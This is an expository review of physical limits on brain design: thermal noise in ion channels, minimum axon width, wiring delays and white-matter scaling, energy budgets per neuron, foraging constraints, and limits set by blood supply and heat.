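Evolution could not eliminate random opening by making better channels. In *Thermal fluctuations set fundamental limits on ion channel function*, Betancourt and Machta (2026) calculated how much better a channel could be. They treated it as a detector of the electric charge in a region beside it, a few nanometres wide. Ions wander in and out of this region at random, so the charge there fluctuates even when the voltage across the whole membrane is steady.

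Measuring for longer averages out some of the fluctuation, and measuring for four times as long halves the error. In 10 microseconds, a single channel could measure the voltage to within about 10 millivolts. In experiments, real sodium channels take between 100 and a few hundred microseconds to respond to a 10-millivolt change, which is within about a factor of ten of the calculated limit. At the gaps in an axon's myelin, where the spike is renewed, they must respond in under 10 microseconds and may be even closer to the limit.

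A cell can do better by combining many channels, because the ions near one channel fluctuate independently of those near another. But heat also makes the charge on the whole membrane fluctuate. All the channels share this error, so averaging does not remove it, and it eventually becomes the main source of noise. For a cell body 20 micrometres across, Betancourt and Machta estimate the remaining error at about 0.25 millivolts in 10 microseconds for slow signals. Getting close to that takes at most one channel per square micrometre if the signal is slow, but between 100 and 10,000 if the cell must respond within 10 microseconds.

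These results make it less likely that a much more sensitive channel is possible but has never evolved. They do not set a minimum axon width, and they depend on how the channel works. In many sodium channels, a charged part of the protein slides when the voltage changes, and this may not be equivalent to measuring the nearby charge. Betancourt and Machta also analysed a detector built around a moving charged plate. They found that its local noise was of a different kind, and they could not rule out a design that beats their limit.

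### Axons that seem too thin

Recent images of mouse neurons suggest that axons may be thinner than older measurements implied. Anatomists usually preserve brain tissue with chemicals before imaging it with an electron microscope. Griswold, Bonilla-Quintana and colleagues (2024), in *Membrane mechanics dictate axonal pearls-on-a-string morphology and function*, froze it under high pressure instead, which keeps membranes closer to their living shape. In the frozen tissue, unmyelinated axons looked like strings of beads, with swellings about 200 nanometres wide joined by links about 60 nanometres wide. Axons in live neurons had the same shape under a high-resolution light microscope, and lost it within five minutes when the researchers added a common chemical preservative.

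The links are narrower than the simulated limit of 80 to 100 nanometres, but voltage spreads over hundreds of beads and links, so a single link matters little compared with their average effect. Treating the beads and links in fresh brain slices as short cylinders with the same membrane throughout gives the axon the same input resistance as a uniform fibre about 90 nanometres wide. On this rough estimate, ordinary mouse axons fall within the range where simulated axons produce many false spikes. Either real axons do too, or their channels and membranes differ from those in the models. The older match between the limit and the thinnest known axons also looks less convincing if chemicals had changed those axons' shape.

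*Morphology of mitochondria in spatially restricted axons revealed by cryo-electron tomography* reports that the narrow parts of axons in cultured hippocampal neurons averaged 81 nanometres wide, with a minimum of 33. Mitochondria, which supply a cell with usable energy, averaged 291 nanometres across in the same cultures. An axon therefore needs wider sections to hold them, however little electrical noise its ion channels make. Some mosquito axons also have these wider sections, called beads, and *Morphological specializations of mosquito CO2-sensing olfactory receptor neurons* describes several that are each filled by a single large mitochondrion.

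Small insects are a more extreme test, although much of the evidence is about parts of the neuron other than the axon. *Synaptic circuitry of identified neurons in the antennal lobe of Drosophila melanogaster* reports that some fibres in the part of the fruit fly's brain that processes smells are very often 0.1 micrometres wide or less where they receive synapses. These fibres may not need to carry spikes.

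Many cell bodies in tiny insects are also smaller than the models allow. Faisal and Laughlin put the limit for a spiking cell body at 3 micrometres. For the parasitic wasp *Trichogramma evanescens*, *Maximized complexity in miniaturized brains* cites an earlier range of 1.2 to 2.8 micrometres. Its own measurements, of neurons that use dopamine, serotonin or octopamine, ranged from 1.4 to 5.7 micrometres. In a separate model, *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding* found that compartments less than 2 micrometres across would fire about 30 times per second without any input, regardless of their channel density. The wasps function despite these modelled limits. Insect cell bodies usually sit to one side of the signal's path, so they may not need to produce spikes. Researchers also know little about the channels in such small compartments.

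### Ways around the limit

A neuron can avoid false spikes by signalling with smoothly varying voltages instead, as the fly photoreceptors that Laughlin's group recorded do. Random channel openings then blur the signal slightly rather than triggering a full-sized false spike, so there is no width at which noise suddenly overwhelms the signal. Schreiber, Machens and colleagues (2002) modelled signals of this kind and found that a particular number of channels carries the most information per unit of energy. Having fewer channels makes signalling less efficient but does not cause it to fail abruptly.

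Without spikes, however, a voltage fades with distance. With the membrane values used above, a steady voltage in a fibre 0.05 micrometres wide would fall to about 37 per cent of its strength after 190 micrometres, which is a very short distance in a human brain. But a cube with the volume of the *Scydosella* beetle's brain would be only 36 micrometres on a side, so a steady signal would keep more than 80 per cent of its strength crossing it. Rapidly changing signals would fade over shorter distances. The smallest brains may therefore be able to use fibres that would be useless in a large one.

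Brains can also reduce noise by averaging a signal over several axons. Four axons of half the width take up the same cross-section as one thick one. Halving the width makes the relative channel noise about 1.7 times as large, but averaging four independent copies of a signal halves the error, so the four thin axons together are slightly less noisy. However, they have twice as much membrane in total, which takes more energy to keep charged. The advantage disappears once the axons are thin enough for false spikes to multiply, because averaging reduces error only by the square root of the number of copies.

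Different channels might change the limit. In the 2007 study, Faisal and Laughlin varied the density and conductance of the channels, the resistance of the membrane and other properties, most of them by up to 50 per cent either way. The noise effects persisted, or else the axon became too noisy to use or stopped producing spikes. The limit is therefore robust for channels like the known ones, but these results don't show what would happen with a sodium channel that let through a tenth as much current. Each opening would disturb the voltage far less, but the axon would need many more channels to produce a spike. Faisal and Laughlin allowed for an exception if an axon's channels and membrane were "very different from known axons".

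The minimum of about 0.1 micrometres is therefore a limit of the fibre's design. Heat will disturb any molecular switch that takes little energy to flip, but the width at which the resulting noise ruins a message depends on the current through one channel, the leakiness of the membrane, the length of the fibre and the use of spikes. Some of these may be hard for evolution to change, and the similar results for squid and rodents suggest that it has not changed them much. But 0.1 micrometres should be treated as an estimate because of the mouse axons.

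Thinning axons to that limit would only modestly increase the number of neurons that fit in the cortex. Faisal and Laughlin cite up to 4 kilometres of local axon per cubic millimetre of grey matter. That length fills about 28 per cent of the tissue at an average width of 0.3 micrometres, and would fill about 3 per cent at 0.1 micrometres. If neurons otherwise stayed the same, the space saved would fit about a third more of them, but they would all communicate through slower and noisier axons.

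## Wiring and delay in larger brains

Smaller neurons and thinner fibres would make room for only a limited number of extra cells in the human cortex. To gain many more, the brain has to grow. Each neuron then has more neurons it could connect to, and its signals have further to travel.

### Why connections outgrow neurons

Suppose that every unit in a network, whether a neuron or a cluster of neurons, sends a separate fibre to every other unit. With U units, each sends U − 1 fibres, so the number of one-way links is

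C = U(U − 1)

If each of 1,000 units sends a link to every other unit, there are 999,000 links. With 2,000 units there are 3,998,000, about four times as many. If each of the 2,000 units had only 999 links, the total would only double, but each unit would reach only about half of the others.

Wen and Chklovskii (2005), in *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter*, estimated how many neurons a fully connected network could have before its signals took too long to arrive. They set the longest tolerable delay at about a millisecond, roughly the duration of a spike, and allowed a fraction of a cubic micrometre for each synapse. This gave a limit of about 10,000 neurons, roughly the number in a cortical column, a small cylinder of tissue running through the thickness of the cortex. With 10 billion neurons, about as many as in the human cortex, the delay would be several seconds.

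The delay would be long because the network would be so large. Ten billion neurons, each linked to all the others, would need about 10²⁰ synapses. At 0.2 cubic micrometres each, the synapses alone would fill 20 cubic metres, about the volume of a small room.

In larger real brains, each processing unit has more links, but not enough to reach the same share of the other units. *Evolution of the human brain* estimates that the human cortex has three times as many processing units as a rhesus monkey's and six times as many myelinated axons. It would need nine times as many axons to connect its units as fully as the monkey's. A human unit therefore has about twice as many long-distance links as a monkey unit, but they reach a share of the cortex about a third smaller.

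### What speed costs

In an axon without myelin, signals travel at a speed proportional to the square root of the diameter, so doubling the diameter adds only about 40 per cent to the speed. In a myelinated axon, speed is roughly proportional to the diameter. Wen and Chklovskii use round figures of 1 metre per second for an unmyelinated axon 1 micrometre in diameter and 5 metres per second for a myelinated one.

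Faster signalling also takes up more space, because an axon's volume grows with the square of its width. To carry signals twice as fast, an unmyelinated axon must be four times as wide and so have 16 times the volume. A myelinated axon needs only twice the width and four times the volume.

The table applies these figures to a 15-centimetre path, about the length of a human brain, and to the corresponding path in a brain of twice the diameter. The last column gives the fibre width needed for a signal to travel the longer path in the same time as the shorter one.

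| Fibre | Speed | Delay over 15 cm | Delay over 30 cm | Width needed to avoid the extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 micrometres, no myelin | 0.55 m/s | 270 ms | 550 ms | 1.2 micrometres |
| 1 micrometre, myelin | 5 m/s | 30 ms | 60 ms | 2 micrometres |
| 3 micrometres, myelin | 15 m/s | 10 ms | 20 ms | 6 micrometres |

Widening all the long fibres to keep the delay constant would quickly become impossible as brains grew. A brain of twice the diameter has eight times the volume and, at the neuron densities typical of primates, about eight times as many neurons. If each neuron sent out one long fibre, there would be eight times as many fibres, each twice as long, and the volume of white matter would increase 16-fold. If every myelinated fibre were also twice as wide, the increase would be 64-fold. White matter takes up about 35 per cent of a 1.4-litre human brain, or half a litre, so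 the enlarged brain would need about 31 litres of it, nearly three times the brain's entire volume. Jan Karbowski, a computational neuroscientist at the Polish Academy of Sciences, described the same problem to Scientific American for the corpus callosum, the bundle of axons that joins the two halves of the brain.

The effect of a longer delay depends on the task. Wang (2004), in *Speed Limits in Mammalian Brains*, estimated that a signal takes 10 to 200 milliseconds to cross a brain and that voltage changes at synapses last 10 to 100 milliseconds. A 30-millisecond delay is therefore no longer than many of the receiving cell's responses, and doubling it would hardly affect a single message. But if two distant areas had to exchange signals back and forth ten times, doubling the delay would raise the total travel time from 0.6 to 1.2 seconds.

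### A few fast fibres and many slow ones

Large brains speed up only some of their connections. Wang, Shultz and colleagues (2008) found in *Functional Trade-Offs in White Matter Axonal Scaling* that between shrews and whales, white matter shifts from compact, slow, unmyelinated axons towards large, fast, myelinated ones. The fastest axons cross the cortex in 1 to 5 milliseconds. By the rule used in the table, a myelinated axon must be about 6 micrometres wide to carry a signal 15 centimetres in 5 milliseconds. Axons that wide have 36 times the cross-section of axons 1 micrometre wide, so a brain has room for relatively few of them.

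Most messages travel more slowly than those carried by the widest axons. In the corpus callosum, a large population of axons has similar widths in different species, and only a few become much wider as brains grow, according to *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter*. In cats, monkeys and rabbits, thick and thin axons run side by side between the same distant regions, so signals can take very different times to arrive. Electrical recordings tend to pick up the fast axons, which can make long-distance communication in the brain look faster than it is.

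*Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons* reports that fibres joining neighbouring areas of the human brain have thinner axons and less myelin than fibres joining distant ones. Thinner fibres take up less space, and a short fibre would gain little from extra speed. At 5 metres per second, a signal covers 3 centimetres in 6 milliseconds, and doubling the axon's width would save only 3 milliseconds.

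*Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* argues that the long conduction times of slow fibres may also be useful, rather than just a "necessary evil". A range of delays could, for example, let signals that left at different times reach a cell together. Wang and colleagues suggest that axons without myelin, whose timing is less precise, may carry information in how often they fire rather than exactly when. The average delay across a brain therefore understates how well it handles urgent signals and matters little for signals whose timing is unimportant.

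### How white matter grows

In the example above, white matter grows 16-fold when grey matter grows eightfold, so white matter scales as the 4/3 power of grey matter. Zhang and Sejnowski (2000), in *A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter*, predicted the same power for mammals, minus a small correction for the thickness of the cortex.

Measurements in primates are slightly lower. *Evolution of the human brain* reports that in monkeys, apes and humans, white matter grows as total brain volume to the power 1.241, and grey matter to the power 0.985. A brain ten times as large thus has about 17 times as much white matter but slightly less than 10 times as much grey. These exponents imply that white matter grows as grey matter to the power of about 1.26.

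Related species are not independent cases, because they inherited many features from the same ancestors. After correcting for this in 18 primate species, *Frontal White Matter Volume Is Associated with Brain Enlargement* found a power of 1.18, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.06 to 1.30. The interval lies above 1, so white matter outgrows grey matter in primates, but below 4/3, the power expected if every neuron in a larger brain still sent out a long fibre of the same width. Since some fibres also get wider, the fibres in larger brains must be fewer or shorter than that prediction assumes.

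White matter's share of the brain rises from 9 per cent in the pygmy marmoset, a tiny monkey, to about 35 per cent in humans. If the trend continued, white matter would take up about half of a 3,000-cubic-centimetre brain, which is close to the sizes at which some models predict a decline in performance. In a 10,000-cubic-centimetre brain it would take up about 65 per cent, though this figure is especially uncertain because no primate has a brain nearly that large.

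A single law may not relate white matter volume to gray matter volume in all mammals. In *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification*, rodents and primates follow separate curves. *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species*, a study of several groups of mammals, also rejects a universal relation and attributes the ratio of the two volumes to the way the cortex folds. If that is right, the growth of white matter is poor evidence that evolution has kept wiring to a minimum, though the fibres still take up space.

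### The best share of wire in grey matter

In grey matter, thicker fibres carry signals faster but also push the cells apart. Chklovskii, Schikorski and Stevens (2002), in *Wiring Optimization in Cortical Circuits*, calculated the balance between these effects that gives the shortest delay. They classed the tissue between cell bodies as either "wire" (axons and dendrites) or everything else, mainly synapses and the branches of glia.

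Suppose wire makes up a share φ of the volume. If every fibre becomes 1 per cent thicker, signals travel 0.5 per cent faster. The tissue also swells, and because the fibres must lengthen to span it, the distances grow by

2φ/(3 − φ) per cent

If wire takes up 30 per cent of the tissue, thickening the fibres increases distances by only 0.22 per cent, so the delay falls. If wire takes up 90 per cent, distances grow by 0.86 per cent and the delay rises. The faster conduction and the longer distances cancel out when the wire's share, φ, is 3/5, so this share is best.

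Chklovskii and colleagues then used electron microscope images of mouse brain to measure how much of the volume wire actually filled. They classified 4,837 outlines of axons, dendrites and other parts in 12 samples. Wire filled 59 per cent of the visual cortex, 62 per cent of the olfactory cortex and 54 per cent of the hippocampus, a region important for memory. The average was 58.5 per cent, plus or minus 4.3.

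The close match is weaker evidence than it looks because, by the same equations, tissue with 40 or 80 per cent wire would be less than 5 per cent slower than the best possible. Natural selection for speed would therefore have only weakly favoured 60 per cent over 50. The share might have another explanation, and Chklovskii and colleagues acknowledge that evolution may have optimised some property they did not consider. The share also depends on how tissue is classified. When they included cell bodies and blood vessels, it was 66 per cent if cell bodies counted as wire and 50 per cent if they did not.

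According to the measurements, a mouse's local circuits would gain almost no speed from thicker or thinner fibres if the fibres' membranes and the rest of the tissue stayed the same. If delays and the loss of signal in the dendrites must stay constant, the tissue holds the most synapses when wire again takes up 3/5 of it. Adding synapses beyond that maximum would require slower or weaker signals, smaller synapses or a different layout. This is a limit of the design, because it depends on how speed varies with width in fibres of this kind.

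### Folding and local modules

Folding shortens the routes between areas. The human cortex has a surface of about 2,000 square centimetres, which laid flat would make a square 45 centimetres on each side, three times the length of the brain. *Evolution of the human brain* calculates that a mouse brain enlarged to human size without changing shape would have a cortex of only about 480 square centimetres. In brain scans of 14 primate species, *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* found that the cortical surface grows as the 0.85 power of the volume of the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain that includes the cortex. If the shape stayed the same, the power would be 2/3.

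Brains save even more wire by not connecting every neuron to every other. Neurons form many links within a local group, or module, and far fewer to distant groups. Mathematicians call this a small-world network, because a few long links are enough to join any two units in a small number of steps. *Evolution of the human brain* estimates that each module in the human cortex connects to about a thousand others, and that a signal can get from one module to almost any other in about two steps.

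Wen and Chklovskii calculated how much time this saves. In their model, each neuron sends a single long, myelinated fibre to another part of the brain. A signal then crosses a human-sized cortex in around 20 milliseconds, compared with several seconds if all the neurons were linked to each other. For a mouse, the delay falls from about 50 milliseconds to 0.6. These figures are reliable only to within a factor of about ten, but the delay in the human cortex falls by a much larger factor than that.

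In the same calculation, the delay does not depend on the width of the long fibres, because fibres twice as wide carry signals twice as fast but a brain made up of them would also be twice as wide. The delay grows with the square root of the number of neurons, so eight times as many neurons would raise it from 20 milliseconds to about 57. The calculation leaves out the space that local circuits take up, so in a real brain thicker long fibres can still reduce the delay until they account for most of the volume.

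Long fibres also slow the circuits they pass through by pushing neighbouring neurons apart. Thicker local fibres cannot fully make up for the extra distance, because the speed of their signals rises only with the square root of their width. Wen and Chklovskii conclude that this is why brains separate grey from white matter. Gathering most of the long fibres into white matter keeps the local circuits compact and fast.

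### Division of labour between the hemispheres

The connections between the two halves of the brain are among its longest. In 1994, James Ringo and colleagues proposed that the left and right halves of large brains specialise in different tasks because signals take so long to cross. When a task needs many quick exchanges, it is faster to complete it on one side and send only the result across. *Evolution of the human brain* suggests that language is such a task, since it needs a lot of local processing in a strict sequence.

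Axon widths are consistent with the proposal. *Difference in axon diameter and myelin thickness*, a study of the axons that link the halves of the mouse brain, notes that a small minority of such axons become wider in larger brains, but not by enough to cancel the extra delay. A large brain would therefore benefit from dividing the work between its halves, but delay did not necessarily cause the division, because avoiding duplicate work on the two sides could favour the same arrangement.

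### Whether specialisation makes a brain smarter

Larger brains also have more distinct cortical areas, which many biologists long took as a mark of intelligence. Mark Changizi, a theoretical neurobiologist, told Scientific American that large brains divide into specialised areas, and into left and right, because they can no longer keep all their neurons well connected. He said that such features do not "tell us that the brain is smarter."

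He compared a mouse with a cow, whose brain he credited with 100 times as many neurons. To connect to the same share of the other neurons, each cow neuron would need 100 times as many synapses as a mouse neuron. The whole brain would then need 10,000 times as many synapses and, if synapses were equally dense in both animals, 10,000 times as much grey matter. A cow's brain therefore has to be more divided than a mouse's, even if its tasks are no harder.

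Changizi's argument undermines the use of specialised areas as evidence of intelligence, but they may still contribute to it. A factory might divide its work because the building has become too large for everyone to talk to each other, and still make better goods once each worker specialises. The argument also doesn't make long connections unimportant. In Edward Bullmore's working-memory study, people with faster and more direct communication between brain areas did better, and he told Scientific American that "you can't simply minimize wiring" without losing some intelligence.

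A growing brain can still add local processing. A module of 10,000 neurons can work as quickly in a large brain as in a small one if long fibres do not crowd it. Twice as many modules could therefore do about twice as much local work if the animal could supply the energy. If each module still had 1,000 long links, it would connect directly to only half as large a share of the others. But 1,000 links lead to as many as a million modules in two steps and a billion in three, so a message would rarely need more than one extra step.

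The benefit of a larger brain would depend on the task. Many modules can search different parts of a scene for a face at the same time, so adding more would help without requiring much long-distance communication. A chain of reasoning that draws on distant areas at every step would take longer in a larger one, although it could use more stored knowledge and might still reach a better answer.

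## Energy supply, blood flow and heat

Extra modules would need extra energy, and the brain already uses a lot for its size. According to *The restless brain*, it makes up about 2 per cent of an adult's weight but uses 20 per cent of the body's energy.

### How much power the brain uses

Researchers estimate the brain's power from the glucose (blood sugar) it takes up. Recent scans that follow a radioactive tracer through the brain give a total of about 17 watts. Levy and Calvert (2021) based an energy audit on such scans in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, and *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026) lists the audit's main figures. The brain leaves about 11 per cent of the glucose unburned. Of the rest, 8.9 watts turn to heat at once and 6.2 watts go into ATP, the molecule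 that carries energy within cells. Nearly all the energy in ATP also ends up as heat, so the brain gives off about 15 watts of heat.

Published figures for the brain's power use differ partly because they include different things. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) gives 9.6 watts for the whole brain, but this includes only the energy in ATP. Burning the glucose used completely would release about 22 watts. The familiar figure of 20 watts matches an older median of 77 milligrams of glucose per minute, cited in Lennie's *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (2003). The figure of 50 watts in Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick's *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain* is about three times too high.

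The brain uses only about 5 per cent more energy during demanding tasks than at rest, or less than one extra watt, according to a review of brain scans described in Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025). Age makes a bigger difference. When children's brains are forming connections fastest, they use more than 60 per cent of the body's resting energy, according to *From fossils to mind*. A human body can therefore devote much more than the adult share of 20 per cent to its brain, at least for a few years.

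### Where the energy goes

Most of the energy neurons use for signalling goes into pumping ions back across the membrane. With each ATP molecule, the pump moves three sodium ions out and two potassium ions in. In *An Energy Budget for Signaling in the Grey Matter of the Brain*, Attwell and Laughlin (2001) estimated how many ions each process moves and converted the totals into ATP. For rodent neurons firing four times per second, they attributed 47 per cent of the energy to spikes and 34 per cent to the effects of glutamate, the main excitatory neurotransmitter, on the receiving cells. They attributed another 13 per cent to maintaining the resting potential, the steady voltage between spikes, and 3 per cent to recycling glutamate.

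The figure for spikes was too high because, as *Synapses* explains, it relied on data from squid. In a squid's axon, potassium starts to leave while sodium is still entering. The two currents partly cancel, so the cell has to pump more ions for the same change in voltage. Mammalian axons waste much less, and *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* reports that the sodium entering during a spike is only 25 per cent above the theoretical minimum. In a revised energy budget for the same firing rate, spikes use about 16 per cent, synapses 44 per cent, and resting potentials and general upkeep 40 per cent.

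These percentages do not apply directly to humans. Lennie estimated that a spike uses 3.3 times as much energy in human cortex as in rat cortex, because human neurons have longer branches and more synapses. But human cortex uses only a third as much glucose per gram, so he concluded that far fewer human neurons must be active at any moment.

### How few neurons can fire at once

Lennie first calculated how much energy one spike uses. He assumed that an average human cortical neuron makes 17,500 synapses and that half of them fail to release neurotransmitter when a spike arrives. Under these assumptions, the receiving cells use 1.2 billion ATP molecules to respond. Carrying the spike through the neuron's fibres uses another 0.92 billion, and releasing and recycling the neurotransmitter brings the total to about 2.4 billion.

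He then worked out how much energy was available. From its glucose use, the cortex makes about 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP molecules per minute. Experiments in which researchers disabled the ion pump with a drug suggested that the pump uses half of this, or 1.7 × 10²¹. Maintaining resting potentials takes 1.3 × 10²¹, which leaves about 3.9 × 10²⁰ for spikes. Each spike requires 2.2 billion ATP molecules for pumping, and Lennie took the cortex to have 19 billion neurons, so the average neuron can afford

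(3.9 × 10²⁰ ÷ 60) / (1.9 × 10¹⁰ × 2.2 × 10⁹) ≈ 0.16 spikes per second

That is about one spike every six seconds. A neuron sending a strong signal fires at about 50 spikes per second, so only about 1 in 312 neurons could fire this fast at once, even if all the others were silent.

The result is sensitive to error because it depends on a small difference between two large numbers. If maintaining resting potentials took 10 per cent less energy, the energy left for spikes would rise by a third. Lennie also relied on Attwell and Laughlin's early figures for spikes. If carrying a spike through the neuron took two-thirds less energy, the average would rise to about 0.22 spikes per second, or 1 strongly active neuron in 230. When Lennie chose several extreme values that all allowed more spikes, he got 0.94 per second, or about 1 in 53. The exact fraction is therefore uncertain, but it remains small.

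*The restless brain* cites a very different estimate, that 60 to 80 per cent of the brain's energy goes to signalling triggered by spikes, but advises caution about the basis for that figure. Lennie's budget for the cortex attributes only about 13 per cent to pumping out the ions that spikes let in. In *Evaluating the gray and white matter energy budgets of human brain function*, Yu, Herman and colleagues (2017) call the division between signalling and other costs "highly debated".

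Even so, a brain with few active neurons need not be less capable, because a few neurons can form many combinations. With 100 neurons, there are 100 ways to have one active and 4,950 ways to have two. Lennie cites calculations in which the most energy-efficient code has 1 to 4 per cent of neurons active. A brain with more energy could run more tasks at once but would not necessarily do each one better.

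### Sending signals costs more than combining them

Levy and Calvert divided energy use into computation, which combines a neuron's inputs, and communication, which sends the result to other cells. *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, an earlier version of their study, gives 0.1 watts of ATP for computation in the human cortex and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication. The communication figure exceeds the 3.1 watts available to cortical grey matter, so it must include fibres in the white matter.

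The estimate that communication uses 35 times as much energy as computation depends on how the costs are assigned. *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020) put the ratio at just over 20. Attwell and Laughlin's budget attributed a third of grey matter's energy use to the effects of glutamate on receiving cells, much of which looks like computation. In the audit that gave the ratio of 35, computation uses only about 3 per cent of the ATP in cortical grey matter.

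If communication uses even several times as much energy as computation, making computation more efficient would save a brain little. Shorter fibres or fewer messages would save more. But as a brain grows, its long fibres grow faster than the grey matter they connect, which works against these savings.

### The price of another neuron

Larger neurons have more membrane to keep charged, but they do not seem to use more energy. In *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, Herculano-Houzel (2011) estimated glucose use per neuron in mice, rats, squirrels, macaques, baboons and humans. She multiplied published rates of glucose use per gram by brain mass and divided by the number of neurons. The number of neurons varied about 1,200-fold between species, but glucose use per neuron varied only 1.4-fold and showed no trend with neuron size.

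On average, a billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories per day, so 86 billion use 516, or 25 watts. This is higher than the direct measurements, partly because it relies on the six-species average and a rounded energy value for glucose. The rule is therefore more useful for comparing brains than for estimating one brain's energy use. It suggests that the human brain uses a lot of energy because it has so many neurons, each of which uses about as much as a mouse neuron.

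Energy use per neuron differs greatly between brain regions. A billion neurons in the cortex use about 15.6 kilocalories per day, even without the white matter that connects them, compared with about 0.9 in the cerebellum. Adding only cortical neurons would therefore require much more energy per neuron than the average.

Six species are also a small sample. Jan Karbowski had earlier estimated that energy use per neuron rises with brain size, though he inferred the number of neurons from a general trend in density. If Herculano-Houzel is right that energy use per neuron is nearly the same across species, human neurons must fire less often than a rat's, because each human spike uses more energy.

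### Feeding hours and cooking

In 2012, Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel used the energy each neuron needs to argue that an ape cannot have both a very large body and a very large brain. In their model, the food an animal gathers per hour is proportional to its body mass raised to the power 0.526. The energy its body needs follows a standard rule for mammals and is proportional to mass raised to the power 0.75. Because needs grow faster than intake, doubling an animal's mass increases the feeding time its body requires by about 17 per cent.

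Suppose an ape has 30 billion neurons, Herculano-Houzel's estimate for an orangutan, and gathers 2,000 kilocalories in eight hours, or 250 per hour. Its neurons use 180 of those kilocalories, and the rest of its body uses 1,820. The table applies the two powers to apes of other sizes that also feed for eight hours.

| Body mass | Gathered (kcal) | Needed by the body (kcal) | Left for the brain (kcal) | Neurons it could feed |
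|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 2,880 | 3,061 | none | none |
| Original | 2,000 | 1,820 | 180 | 30 billion |
| Half | 1,389 | 1,082 | 307 | 51 billion |
| One third | 1,122 | 798 | 324 | 54 billion |
| One tenth | 596 | 324 | 272 | 45 billion |

No ape in this example, whatever its size, can eat enough in eight hours a day to support 86 billion neurons. At the original body size, the extra 56 billion neurons would use 336 kilocalories per day and add about 80 minutes of feeding, taking time the animal needs for sleep, travel and watching for predators.

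Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel proposed that cooking removed this constraint. Cooked food takes less chewing and releases more of its energy in digestion, so each hour of feeding yields more energy. In the example, a 17 per cent higher yield would let the original ape support 86 billion neurons without feeding for longer. A small gain in yield makes a large difference because the body's needs stay the same, so all the extra energy can go to the brain.

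Better raw food could have the same effect. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* points out that the power of 0.526 comes from only 10 species of non-human primates that eat mostly plants, and that the model leaves out the meat and fat early humans may have added to their diet. It recalculates the trade-off assuming that energy gathered per hour does not depend on body mass. The half-sized ape in the example would then still gather 2,000 kilocalories, enough for about 150 billion neurons. The limit for smaller apes therefore comes almost entirely from the assumed link between body size and foraging.

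*The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* reviews three explanations of how mammals meet the energy demands of large brains and finds that none holds for all groups. For apes and humans, it favours the idea that brain size depends on how much energy a mother can provide early in her offspring's development. If so, food would still limit brain size, but the mother's supply would matter more than the offspring's own feeding time as an adult.

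### Blood vessels and heat

Blood supplies the brain with glucose and oxygen and carries away its heat. In *The influence of metabolic energy on neural computation*, Laughlin (2013) wrote that energy supply and heat loss "ultimately limit processing power" in any ordinary computing device. This raises the question of how large a brain could grow before either became a problem.

Cochrane and colleagues ruled out pumping as the main obstacle to a larger brain. A heart can pump far more blood than a human's does, as whale hearts do. Blood also needs little extra pressure to flow through a larger brain, because each new artery is wider than the ones it feeds and so resists the flow less. They calculated that friction would use up at most 7.2 kilopascals of pressure in a brain of any size, while a human heart produces roughly 13.

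However, the vessels take up a growing share of the brain as it gets larger. Suppose eight equal brains merge into one with twice the radius. Each part keeps its own vessels, but the new brain also needs a main artery and vein to reach them. These must carry eight times as much blood as the largest vessels in each part. If the blood flows no faster, they need eight times the cross-section. They must also be twice as long, so they have 16 times the volume in a brain only eight times as large. Once the network has several levels of branching, the vessels' share of the brain roughly doubles each time the radius doubles.

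Cochrane and colleagues put the present share at about one fourteenth. Each doubling of the radius doubles that share, so it would first exceed half after three doublings, when it would reach four sevenths. The brain would then have 512 times its present volume. The remaining three sevenths would hold about 240 times as much working tissue as a human brain has now, close to their figure of 250.

The derivation by Cochrane and colleagues supports the much higher limit, but later in the same paper they apply the doubling to brain "size" as if it meant volume. On that reading, vessels would fill over half of a brain only eight times as large as ours.

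Even the higher limit depends on the design, because it assumes that the largest vessels run through the middle of the brain. In a human brain, many of the main arteries branch over the surface and send smaller ones inward. The limit also assumes that each gram of tissue needs the same blood flow whatever the brain's size. Across Herculano-Houzel's six species, glucose use per gram fell by about a quarter for every eightfold increase in brain mass. If that trend continued in larger brains, the vessels' share would rise more slowly.

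Heat is a weaker constraint. Cochrane and colleagues concluded that it was unlikely to limit a human-type brain until the brain had at least ten times its present diameter, or a thousand times its present volume.

Heat matters little because almost all of the brain's heat comes from burning glucose with oxygen, and the blood that delivers the oxygen also takes the heat away. A litre of oxygenated blood carries about 200 millilitres of oxygen, enough to release around 4 kilojoules. Even if the brain used all of it, the blood would warm by only about 1 °C. This figure does not depend on the size of the brain, so a larger brain with enough blood to supply its oxygen would also have enough to cool it, provided the rest of the body could shed the heat.

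### What extra energy would buy

Doubling the number of neurons in a human brain would require roughly 500 more kilocalories per day, about as much as 200 grams of bread provides. The foraging ape in the example would have to feed for two more hours to get that energy, so the food constraint can be severe in the wild. It can almost disappear for an animal with a reliable food supply, such as a person with a full kitchen.

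It is less clear whether existing brains would work better with more energy. Lennie cites scans in which glucose use in the visual cortex was about 50 per cent higher when people looked at a rich, flickering pattern than when they rested in darkness or with their eyes closed. Blood vessels can thus supply at least one region with much more glucose than it uses at rest. Synapses may have little energy in reserve, though. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* reports that when researchers suddenly blocked ATP production, the endings of axons became much worse at recovering the membrane they use to package neurotransmitter. The endings therefore depend on a steady supply of energy, but this result does not show that they would work better with a larger one.

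Energy limits may have shaped the brain even if healthy brains rarely run short of energy, because natural selection could have reduced the brain's demand to fit its usual supply. *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex* (2026) argues that energy limits can strongly influence the evolution of a cortex with as many neurons as the human neocortex.

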